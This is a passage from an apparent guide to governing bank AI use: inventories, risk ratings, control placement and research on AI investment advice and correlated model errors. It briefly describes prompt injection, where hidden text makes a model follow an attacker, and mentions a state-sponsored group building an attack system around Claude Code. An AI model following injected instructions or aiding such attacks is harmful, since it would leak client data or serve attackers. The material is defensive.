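A bank that works in several of these countries can keep one inventory instead of four, with a record for each model linked to a separate entry for each of its uses. The UK supervisor can then see the models, and MAS can see both the models and their uses.

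### What banks publish about their own registers

Banks rarely publish their inventories, but some give totals. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, reported in 2025 that it had more than 1,500 AI models in over 370 use cases. About four models per use is typical of conventional machine learning, where a single fraud check may combine several narrow models. A general-purpose model reverses the ratio, and the example bank has one model with five uses. A bank that reports only how many models it has would therefore appear to use less AI after replacing ten narrow models with one general one.

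JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote in April 2024 that the bank had more than 400 AI use cases in production. By 2025, about 200,000 employees had access to LLM Suite, the bank's internal assistant built on language models. Neither JPMorgan nor DBS explained how it counted use cases, so outsiders can't tell whether LLM Suite counts as one or many, and the two banks' totals can't be compared. Both totals come from the banks' own publicity.

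In 2024 the Spanish bank BBVA gave staff about 3,000 licences for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for companies. Within about five months they had built more than 2,900 custom assistants, each with its own saved instructions. Many were probably trivial or soon abandoned, but an inventory with a single entry for "ChatGPT Enterprise" wouldn't show whether any of them assessed customers or job applicants.

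DBS has also described its PURE framework for reviewing new uses, under which staff ask whether a use of data is purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. The "unsurprising" test is helpful for a general-purpose model. Clients would expect the bank to use their letters to answer them, but many would be surprised if it also used the letters to guess who is about to lose their job. Both uses could rely on the same model, so a review of the model alone would miss the difference.

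### The US federal inventory

The US government has the largest public inventory of AI uses. An executive order of December 2020 requires most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 2,100 entries, and agencies classed about 350 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked agencies' AI inventories several times. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and that 15 of those 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Some lacked required details, such as a project's stage. In a 2024 audit of the Department of Homeland Security, GAO looked at two cybersecurity entries and found that one wasn't AI. The department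 had a process for reviewing entries, but the reviewers didn't check whether the tools were AI.

GAO also found that the AI uses listed by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that their generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Some of this increase probably came from better reporting. A bank's board should interpret a rising total with similar care, because it could reflect more AI use, more complete reporting or both.

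Since April 2025, agencies have classed AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. People can disagree about what counts as "principal". An official who reads an AI summary before refusing a benefit could say the summary was only one of several inputs, even if it was the only document they read. A bank will have the same problem when it asks its staff how much they rely on AI.

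Outsiders can spot uses missing from a published inventory, but they can't see a bank's unpublished one. The federal audits suggest that someone needs to check even public inventories against how agencies actually use AI, so a bank should plan for that check from the start.

### From finding a use to reviewing it

The bank can build its inventory in six steps:

1. Find the uses, by asking staff and by looking at technical and purchasing records.
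2. Write an entry for each use, in words that the people doing the work would recognise.
3. Rate the use before taking any controls into account.
4. Approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions, and record who decided.
5. Link the entry to the records for the system and the model behind it.
6. Set a date for the next review, and close the entry when the use ends.

Finding uses is the hardest part. ASIFMA asked MAS whether firms should rely on automated discovery tools, staff attestations or both. The bank needs both, because each misses different things. From network logs, the bank can see that the personnel department sent a lot of text to an assistant, but not that the text was CVs. A manager can explain what the team does with the assistant, but may not think of a transcription tool as AI. Invoices and expense claims also help, since staff who pay for a chatbot often claim the money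 back.

If the bank searches in two separate ways, it can also estimate how many uses it has missed. Suppose a staff survey finds 60 uses, a review of logs and invoices finds 50, and 30 uses appear in both. The estimated total is:

N ≈ (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

The two searches found 80 different uses between them, so about 20 are probably still missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes the searches are independent, which is rarely quite true at a bank. Someone who hides a tool from the survey may also run it on a personal phone, where the logs won't show it. The number missing is therefore likely higher than 20.

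The wording of the survey question also matters. Staff will report more uses if asked "Which tools write, summarise, sort or score something for you?" than if asked "Do you use AI?", which tends to make people think of chatbots. Some of the tools they report will turn out not to be AI, but the bank can remove those later.

The rating should start with impact, meaning the worst realistic harm to a client, an applicant or the bank. If people usually accept the output without checking it, the bank raises the rating by one level, so a low-impact use becomes medium. Complexity doesn't lower the rating, but it can determine how much testing the use needs. This approach covers all three of MAS's factors and addresses most of the industry's objection to complexity.

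Averaging the factors would be a mistake. On a scale of 1 to 3, a simple tool that helps decide on loans might score 3 for impact, 2 for reliance and 1 for complexity. Its average of 2 would make it a medium risk, although a wrong refusal harms the applicant just as much when the tool is simple.

The inherent rating should determine who approves the use. If the residual rating did, an owner could write "a human checks every answer" on the form and avoid a review of whether anyone has time to do so. The residual rating is still useful after approval, once the bank has evidence that its controls work. The bank chooses those controls after it assigns the inherent rating.

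Approval should cover a stated purpose, named users and a limited period. Pilots need inventory entries too. ASIFMA wanted small pilots to be able to go live before testing was complete, which can be reasonable for low-risk tools. But a pilot with 20 users can keep growing without anyone deciding to launch it. An end date and a maximum number of users on the entry would force that decision.

The link to the model record saves work and lets the bank answer questions it couldn't answer from separate forms. If the developer announces it will withdraw a model version in March, the bank can list every affected use in a minute. The bank can also see how much depends on one supplier, which matters because MAS, in its draft, asked firms to review risks across all their AI periodically. Each use should link to its system, and the system to the model, because the same model may be part of both the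 office assistant and the credit product, with different instructions and data.

### The fields of a good entry

Someone who has never met the team should be able to read the entry and decide which laws apply. The fields below are enough for most uses.

| Field | What to write | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number | The task, in plain words | Only the product's name |
| Purpose | What the bank does with the output | "Improve efficiency" |
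| Boundaries | Nearby tasks that the approval doesn't cover | Left empty |
| Owner | A named manager in the business | The IT department |
| Users | Which staff or clients, and how many | "All staff" |
| People affected | Whose money, job or data is at stake | Listing only the users |
| Data | What goes in, including personal data | Only the data the designers expected |
| Output and reliance | What comes out, who checks it and how often they change it | "Human in the loop" |
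| Legal position | The bank's role, the system's class and the relevant conduct rules | A risk rating instead of a legal class |
| Links | System, model, supplier and contract | A model name with no version |
| Deployments | Country, channel, settings and start date | One line for the whole group |
| Ratings | Inherent and residual, with a reason for each | A number without a reason |
| Approval | Who approved it, when and on what conditions | A committee name without a date |
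| Evidence | Tests, complaints and incidents | The supplier's brochure |
| Review | Date of the next review, or the date the use ended | "Annual", with no date |

The *purpose*, *people affected*, *output and reliance* and *legal position* fields need the most care, because errors in them put a use under the wrong rules. A missing contract number is only an inconvenience. For a low-risk use, the bank could shorten the data, evidence and deployment fields to a line each.

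The boundaries field is easy to neglect because it describes things that nobody is doing yet, but it becomes useful when a team wants to extend a tool. If the entry for the office assistant lists "no assessment of loan or job applicants", the loan team's leader can see that the plan to rate applicants needs a new approval.

The legal field should also mark any provisional classification, so that a later reader doesn't take it as final.

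### When to split an entry

The bank should create separate entries when two uses differ in purpose, the people they affect, how much people rely on the output, or the law that applies. Differences in department, wording or model version don't justify separate entries on their own. To decide, the bank can check whether one rating and one approval could accurately cover both uses.

| Two uses | What differs | Entries |
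|---|---|---|
| Summarising research for analysts in Dublin and in Frankfurt | The office | One, with two deployments |
| Summarising research for analysts and for clients | People affected and law | Two |
| Drafting investment letters and change-of-address letters | Purpose and law | Two |
| Screening CVs for branch jobs and for head office jobs | The vacancy | One |
| Ranking job applicants and ranking staff for promotion | Purpose and people affected | Two |
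| Chatbot answers in German and in English under the same rules | The language | One, with separate tests |

The credit product needs two entries, even though both deployments assess the same kind of loan. The bank relies on the output much more on the German website than in the Irish branches, where a loan officer reads each application, so a single rating would be too high for Ireland or too low for Germany.

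When a use spans two countries, the bank often needs only a separate deployment line for each country under the same entry. If Irish and German rules impose the same duty and differ only in the wording of a notice, the bank can record both notices under one entry. It should split the entry when the law changes what the bank may do or who must approve it. For example, a chatbot that gives targeted support in the UK should have a separate entry from one in Ireland, because the UK permission doesn't apply in Ireland.

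If every prompt had its own entry, the inventory would have thousands of lines and nobody would read it. The bank can use one entry for low-impact office work, such as tidying notes, translating internal emails and summarising public documents, if the entry lists the tasks it covers. A task gets its own entry when it affects an identifiable client, applicant or employee, or when a team saves it as a standing instruction for regular work. An employee who asks for a better opening to an internal memo doesn't have to register anything, but the loan team has to register its use.

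### A completed entry

The bank's advisers use the office assistant to draft letters to investment clients. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and number | UC-014, drafting investment letters to existing clients |
| Purpose | Produce a first draft that an adviser edits, signs and sends |
| Boundaries | No letters to prospective clients, no replies to complaints, no automatic sending |
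| Owner | Head of investment advice, Ireland |
| Users | 60 advisers |
| People affected | About 9,000 retail clients |
| Data | Adviser's notes, research summaries, client's name and holdings |
| Output and reliance | A letter of up to two pages. Advisers changed the substance of 31 of 100 drafts in the pilot |
| Legal position | Bank is deployer. Purpose not listed in Annex III. Letters can contain personal recommendations, so suitability and fair-communication rules apply |
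| Links | System S-003 (office assistant), model M-001 (licensed language model) |
| Deployments | D-022, Ireland, English, advisers' desktops, since 14 September 2026 |
| Ratings | Inherent: high, because a bad recommendation could cost a client much of their savings. Residual: high until the first quarterly check |
| Approval | AI risk committee, 7 September 2026, for six months and up to 60 users |
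| Evidence | In the pilot, 8 of 100 drafts left out an important risk, and advisers caught 6 of them |
| Review | 7 March 2027 |

The residual rating is still high because of the pilot result recorded in the evidence field. Advisers missed two of the eight faulty drafts, so two letters in every hundred would have reached clients without an important risk warning. If the advisers send 200 letters a week, about four would lack the warning. The pilot was small, so the true rate could be well above or below 2%, and the bank should have the figure checked on a larger sample before it lowers the rating.

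The entry wouldn't cover change-of-address letters, which need their own, lighter entry. It also wouldn't allow the advisers to use the assistant for complaints. If a client complains about a bad recommendation, the assistant that helped write the recommendation shouldn't draft the reply, at least until someone has thought about the risk.

This entry links to two technical records, although advisers work with one product. If the supplier adds a web search to the assistant, the bank updates S-003 and reviews every use linked to it. If the developer replaces the model, the bank starts from M-001, which is also linked to the chatbot and the credit product.

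### How inventories fail

An inventory can look complete and still miss the bank's riskiest uses. The most likely cause is a single entry called "assistant" with a purpose such as "general productivity". That description may have been accurate when 50 people used the tool to tidy emails. Two years later, 10,000 people may have access, and some may use it to summarise complaints or compare job candidates.

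The bank can spot this by comparing the entry with actual use. Large numbers of users, saved instructions and connected data sources are warning signs. The bank can then read a random sample of prompts, with privacy safeguards. If a risky task makes up 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance. Rarer tasks need larger samples or a search for words such as "applicant" and "creditworthy".

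Unregistered tools have no inventory entry to check, but the bank can spot them through traffic to AI websites, odd expense claims or letters in a style the adviser has never used. Punishing the first people who come forward would make the rest hide their use more carefully. The bank is likely to learn more from a short amnesty followed by quick decisions on what people report, because staff with a deadline will go back to the free chatbot if approval takes four months.

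Suppliers can add AI to software the bank already owns. For example, a video-call program might start summarising meetings after an update, or a recruitment database might start suggesting the "best match". The bank's inventory entry for the software, if it has one, still describes a product without AI. ASIFMA asked what MAS meant by "introduced" AI and whether background tools such as copilots counted.

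Its proposal to focus notification duties on general-purpose AI providers would suit other suppliers and reduce paperwork, but a "best match" button can affect an applicant more than a new version of a general model does. A bank can handle the volume by asking each software supplier, when a contract starts or renews, which functions use AI and whether the bank can switch them off. It should also require notice of any new function that scores or ranks people. For other functions, someone in IT can read the release notes.

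Duplicate entries can give the same use conflicting risk ratings. The personnel department may have registered the CV screener under the vendor's name and rated it high, while IT registered the same tool as "recruitment workflow" and rated it low. A manager looking for permission may then rely on the lower rating. Duplicates also inflate the total that the board sees. The bank can find many of them by sorting entries by system, supplier and owner, then checking whether similar entries differ in purpose, people, reliance or law.

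It is harder to prove that an owner chose a rating to avoid review. Suppose the form scores each of three factors from 1 to 5, and a total of 10 or more sends the use to a committee. If 48 uses score 9 and only 6 score 10, owners are probably adjusting their answers. Some may choose "moderate" without intending to mislead, because a higher rating could mean a two-month wait.

The bank can test this by hiding the ratings on a sample of entries and asking someone from outside the business line to rate them again from the facts alone. If that person rates 10 out of 40 entries higher and only one lower, most of the errors favour the owners. Rewriting the questions may help more than reminding owners again to be honest. For example, the bank could replace "How serious is the impact?", which is a matter of opinion, with "Can the output affect whether someone gets a loan, a job or investment advice?",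 which has an answer that an auditor can check.

Internal audit should test the inventory in two ways. To find outdated entries, an auditor picks 20 entries and visits the teams to see whether the work matches the description. To find missing entries, the auditor picks 20 teams, watches what they do and checks whether the inventory includes it. A bank that only does the first test could report that every entry is accurate while half of its uses have no entry.

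## Assigning controls to the model, the use case or the deployment

Once the inventory links the bank's five uses to one model, the bank can decide where each control belongs. The choice affects how much work the bank does and which faults it misses.

### What each level does well and badly

Model-level controls save the most work. For example, text hidden in a document can sometimes make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's, an attack called prompt injection. If the licensed model is prone to this, all five uses have the problem, and one round of tests can reveal it. DCSA, a US defence security agency, similarly argues that sharing security controls across systems leaves far fewer to document and test for each one.

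A single standard for the whole model has to fit uses with very different stakes. If the bank applies its strictest rule, an analyst has to wait for a colleague to approve a summary that no client will see. If it applies the mildest rule, the chatbot's answers reach clients with no more checking than an analyst's notes get.

Assigning controls to the use case makes sense because harm and legal duties arise from how a model is used. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* takes this approach because applications need different levels of control. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and safeguards written by members of an open-source foundation for finance, also suggests working out which risks matter for each use. According to Baker McKenzie, the amount of explanation a firm owed under MAS's draft could depend on how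 far the final decision relied on AI and how much it affected customers. Both factors differ between summarising research and making loans.

However, use-case owners tend to miss faults that affect several use cases. Suppose the model sometimes reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. An analyst corrects a date in a summary, a loan officer corrects one from a payslip, and a recruiter doesn't notice the error. Each owner sees at most one isolated error, so nobody reports a fault in the model. Open-ended assistants are also difficult to control this way, because an owner can't choose controls for tasks that staff haven't thought of yet.

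The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that use-based rules can be just as onerous as rules on models, partly because compliance costs deter companies from adopting AI. Similarly, a bank that demanded a full control plan for every minor use would probably deter its own staff from using AI.

Deployment-level controls catch differences in data, users and country. A credit assessment that works in a bank's Irish branches may do worse on its German website, where applicants type in their own figures. But five uses in three countries through two channels could mean 30 deployments, and a team that has to run 30 similar tests may well copy results from one to the next.

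### The argument over model-level safety

Some researchers think model-level controls are the wrong way to pursue safety. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A phishing email may ask someone to open a link about an urgent deadline, as many ordinary emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, to be outside the model.

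The bank's client letters have a similar problem. When an adviser asks for a friendly letter about a fund, the model has no information about whether anyone has checked that the fund suits the client, and better training wouldn't supply it.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection. They exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. Bad financial advice from a chatbot looks much more like that kind of overreliance than like phishing, so the bank can't use the essay to justify skipping tests of the model.

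*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), argues that some safety measures belong with the model and others with the system or the deployment. The case for model-level duties is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a model can break into computer networks, an attacker who gets access to it will use it without the controls a bank would apply. The developer can test for that ability before deciding whether to release the model.

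Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 judgment that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection now looks dated. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw. The paper also cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

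These cases support duties at both levels, because each combined a capable model with tools. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to make a system more capable without a better base model: more computing time per answer, better software around the model, and access to restricted data or equipment. A developer can't try every combination before release. Goemans and colleagues want to add rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud services. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if duties moved to others, but they say that rules for models should stay.

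*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "upstream" work on models with the "downstream" tradition of safety engineering, which would assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. Most of a bank's controls are downstream in this sense.

### Why duties on users alone can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a mathematical argument for placing duties at both levels. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to safety level s₀ and a specialist company, such as the bank's software vendor, raises it to s₁. The two share revenue that grows with the final level of safety, and each pays for the safety it adds:

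Developer's profit = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

Vendor's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. The table uses invented values of 4 for r, 1/2 for δ, and 1 for both c₀ and c₁. In the full model, the companies also bargain over δ.

| Minimum safety required by law | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Vendor's profit |
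|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the vendor only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the vendor | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

If a weak rule applies only to the vendor, the developer stops investing in safety because the vendor has to reach the required safety level of 1.8 anyway. The product is then less safe than it would be with no rule. With suitable rules on both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation, since each can count on the other's contribution.

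Real safety isn't a single number, and a developer with a reputation to protect wouldn't stop investing in it entirely. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer notes that the model doesn't measure any existing law. Still, a supplier that expects the bank to catch every fault has less reason to prevent faults itself, so the bank's contract should require some safety work from the supplier, even for uses the bank tests thoroughly.

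### Advice changes with the tools and the client

Studies of AI financial advice show how much results can change while the model stays the same. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 fictional clients and asked four OpenAI models to build each one a portfolio from 20 investment products. They then fitted simple statistical models to see which client details predicted the portfolios.

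For most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. Such a model might recommend much the same portfolio to a 35-year-old and a 70-year-old who both call themselves adventurous. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the predictive weight was spread more evenly.

Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search. All four models spread clients' money across more kinds of investment, but three also gave different clients more similar portfolios. The study covers only one developer's models and forced them to search every time, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. It is still good evidence that a bank can't assume that a suitability result for the model alone holds for a product with tools.

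Clients' answers can matter even more than tools. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked the same people the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. About 41% changed their answer. The researchers gave seven models from five providers the profiles of 800 of these households, changing only the risk answer.

Across the seven models, the average change in the recommended share of stocks ranged from 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points. Among households whose answer had changed, the average was 24 to 35 points. Repeating the same request changed the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people's attitudes did change after the 2008 crisis, but the recommendations changed about as much with answers from a separate study that asked people twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

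Bakshi and colleagues also estimated how far an adviser should trust a changed answer:

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Here ρ is the correlation between people's two answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and wealth predict. When a client's answer moves by one level, the best estimate of the client's real attitude moves by only a third of a level. Discounting answers this way would cut the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. This assumes that a model told that an answer is very reliable treats it as it would treat the client's real attitude.

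The most useful remedy was asking the client a clarifying question. In a scripted test, this cut the average swing caused by an answer the client later corrected from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a change. Simply warning the models that answers are unreliable had the side effect of raising the stock share they recommended from 4% to 22% for clients who wanted no risk at all.

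All seven models had this weakness, so the bank wouldn't fix it by switching supplier. The owner of the advice use case can fix much of it by changing what the chatbot asks, so the change is a use-case control. Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not clients' losses, so the bank would still need to check whether the question leads to better outcomes.

Average results can hide bad advice too. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models, all choosing among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The most cautious AI configuration would have turned £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years. The average human recommendation would have produced £230,700 before fees, or about £190,300 after a typical 1% annual fee.

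One configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations, but it may still have given some clients the wrong portfolio, since swapping two clients' portfolios would leave the spread unchanged. The researchers recommend testing each model individually and at the client level.

Another reason to look at deployments separately is that their users differ. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), which combines survey responses with simulations, reports that the advice people get varies with their gender, financial literacy and experience of AI, and depends on what they ask as well as on the model. If the bank tests its chatbot with confident investors and then opens it to first-time savers, the test results may not apply to the new users.

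### Benchmark scores and finished products

Developers usually report a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Testers often send these questions to the model through an API, which lets software call the model directly, but clients and staff normally use a finished product with its own hidden instructions and filters.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared how models performed through the API and through the chat website. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They sent the two requests in each pair within seconds of each other and repeated each pair five times, with memory and personalisation off.

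Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites, and repeated answers agreed 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model sides with users regardless of who is right, but some systems did better on the website in other tests.

The models' ranking also changed between the API and the website. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% through the API and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 87.3%, but on the website Sonnet scored 88.3% and Haiku 89.0%. A bank that used the API scores to choose between the website versions could have picked the worse one for that task.

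Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website results by adding approximate copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests. The average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points for the five systems they could test this way. Changing the models' settings didn't reliably close it either.

They couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap. That weakens any claim about the cause, but the bank still can't rely on the API scores. If the bank can't confirm that a supplier tested the version its clients use, it needs to test the finished product itself.

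### Errors that several models share

The evidence so far favours assigning controls to the use case or deployment, but shared errors are a good reason to keep some controls at the model level. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

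Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys a second model as a safeguard may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially if both models are among the most accurate available.

Kim and colleagues found that this distorts automated checking. A model marking the answers of weaker models gave them too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. If the bank uses a stronger model to mark its chatbot, it should compare a sample of those marks with marks from someone who knows the products.

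They also simulated hiring, using 20 models' ratings of real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject, so not all of the gap is unfair exclusion. But a bank that checks only its own shortlist couldn't see this pattern.

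Running more copies of one model helps very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a paper from June 2026, describes a market in which ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts their combined value at about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula is:

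Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N copies of a model whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent copies. For the Llama models in the experiment, ρ was 0.588, so ten copies were equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.588), or about 1.6, independent copies. The group was 67.6% accurate, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

Researchers can overstate shared error, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all three models err in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of shared error depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and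 questions the study includes.

The bank's easiest response is to keep a shared fault log for each model. The analyst, the loan officer and the recruiter would each report wrong dates under the model's inventory number, and someone would review the reports together.

### Four questions for placing a control

The bank should place each control at the highest level where its evidence stays valid. Evidence stays valid at a level if a test done there would give much the same result for everything below it. Four questions help to find that level:

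1. **What failure does the control address?** "Inaccuracy" is too broad. "A client letter leaves out an important risk" is specific enough to test.
2. **What does the failure depend on?** It may depend on the model's training, the product's instructions and tools, the task, or local data and staff. The lowest level that makes a real difference usually decides the answer.
3. **Who can observe it?** The developer can inspect training data but will never see the bank's letters. A control needs someone who can tell when it has failed.
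4. **Which law names the responsible party?** The bank can use another company's evidence, but it can't hand over a duty that the law gives to the bank.

Whether an investment letter leaves out an important risk depends on the model, the letter's purpose and the notes that advisers supply. An adviser or reviewer who knows the investment can spot the omission, but the developer can't, and it is the bank that owes its clients fair communications. The accuracy test therefore belongs to the use case of drafting investment letters, and one test can cover every office that writes similar letters in the same language. If the German office starts using the tool, it needs its own test sample, because a model may leave out different things in German.

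Sometimes the answers point to different levels. Human oversight of the credit product, for example, depends on both the vendor's screen and the bank's staffing. The bank should then split the control. DCSA calls this a hybrid control, with one part shared and another specific to the system.

### Eleven common controls

The table applies the four questions to the bank. The main level is where the bank gathers most of its evidence for a control, and the last column shows the part of the control that belongs at another level.

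| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence stays valid for | Main level | Part at another level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | The model can help with serious cyberattacks | The tested version, before anyone adds powerful tools | Model, by the developer | System: limits on tools |
| Supplier due diligence | The supplier fails or withholds information | Everything under the contract | Model | Use case: extra questions about sensitive data |
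| Security testing | Hidden text makes the product leak client data | Installations with the same tools and data connections | System | Deployment: test of each new data source |
| Logging | Nobody can find out what the product told a client | All uses of the product | System | Use case: how long to keep records |
| Accuracy tests | The output is wrong or leaves something out | The same task with similar material | Use case | Deployment: sample for each language |
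| Suitability checks | An investment doesn't fit the client | One recommendation to one client | Each recommendation | Use case: what to ask and how to decide |
| Human review | A reviewer approves a bad output | Staff with similar training and workload | Deployment | Use case: what reviewers must check |
| Fairness tests | The product treats some groups worse | Similar applicants and data | Deployment | Use case: which differences are acceptable |
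| Disclosure | Clients don't know they are dealing with AI | One channel in one country | Deployment | System: a notice built into the product |
| Access limits | Staff use the product for an unapproved task | One installation's settings | Deployment | Use case: list of permitted users |
| Shut-off | A fault keeps reaching people | The part that the switch controls | Deployment | Model: a switch for faults in every use |

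Suitability is the extreme case, because the bank must assess it for each client. The bank can test whether its procedure includes the right questions and reuse that procedure, but it cannot infer from one client's result that the same fund suits the next.

How well human review works depends on the people doing it, though it often looks like a use-case control because the bank writes one instruction for everyone. If officers in Dublin read 15 assessments a day and officers in Cork read 60, the same instruction could catch most errors in one branch and few in the other. The bank should test each branch by adding known errors to a sample of assessments and counting how many the officers catch, and it should remove those errors before they can affect anyone.

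Who has to disclose the use of AI depends on the jurisdiction. The EU requires the chatbot's provider to build in a notice, while Hong Kong's regulator expects the licensed firm to tell its clients. A bank could meet the EU requirement with the vendor's notice and still have to check that the notice appears on the screen its Hong Kong clients see.

A firm that may have to shut off an AI product needs another way to do the product's work. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS's draft asked firms to have contingency plans for high-risk AI. For the credit product, that could mean having loan officers who can still assess applications by hand. If nobody has done so for two years, turning off the product may stop lending altogether.

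Published frameworks mix levels in similar ways. According to Linklaters, the MindForge consortium's executive handbook deals separately with risk management for the whole organisation, suppliers and individual use cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI. NIST renamed them *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. They cover assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers.

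These NIST "use cases" are types of system. The assistant category would cover using an office assistant both to draft client letters and to rank job applicants. That may be fine for protecting data, the project's aim, but it won't help the bank decide who should read a letter before it goes out.

### When to rely on an inherited control

In NIST's definition of *control inheritance*, a system is protected by controls that others develop, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The bank should check that all five are done. A supplier that built a content filter two years ago and hasn't tested it since has only developed and implemented it.

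The bank may rely on an inherited control if all of these are true:

- The evidence covers the version and settings that the bank uses.
- Nothing that the bank adds, such as data, tools, a new language or different users, is likely to change the result.
- Someone still monitors the control and has agreed to tell the bank if it fails.
- No law requires the bank to do the work itself.

A data centre's locks and guards usually meet these conditions, because they protect a research summary and a loan file equally well. If the supplier tested its content filter only in English, the bank has to retest it for the German chatbot. If a benchmark result was obtained through the API, the bank has to rerun the benchmark on the finished product before relying on the result for that product.

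The bank can sometimes avoid a full retest by first running a small sample at the lower level and comparing it with the inherited result. If the supplier reports a 5% error rate, the bank should expect about 10 errors in 200 of its own cases, and 20 or more would justify a full test. If the monitoring has lapsed, a sample shows only that the control works today, so the bank also needs someone to take over the monitoring.

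The bank stays responsible when an inherited control fails, even if a supplier runs it. The owner of each use should therefore read the evidence for each inherited control before signing for it, and the inventory should list these controls under each use. If a shared filter fails, the bank can then see immediately which uses relied on it.

A high-impact use needs at least one further control that wouldn't fail for the same reason. For client letters, this could be a fixed rule that blocks any letter that names a fund but omits the bank's standard risk warning for it. The rule would miss subtler omissions, but it would still work when the model and the filter both let a bad letter through.

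## Reassessing after the use, the model or its tools change

The evidence behind each control covers one version of a model doing a certain task with certain tools. Between reviews, staff can find new tasks for a product, the developer can replace the model, and the vendor can add features. If the bank reviews its uses only once a year, a use could change and go unnoticed for eleven months, so the bank has to decide in advance which events require it to reassess an approval early.

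### When staff find a new use

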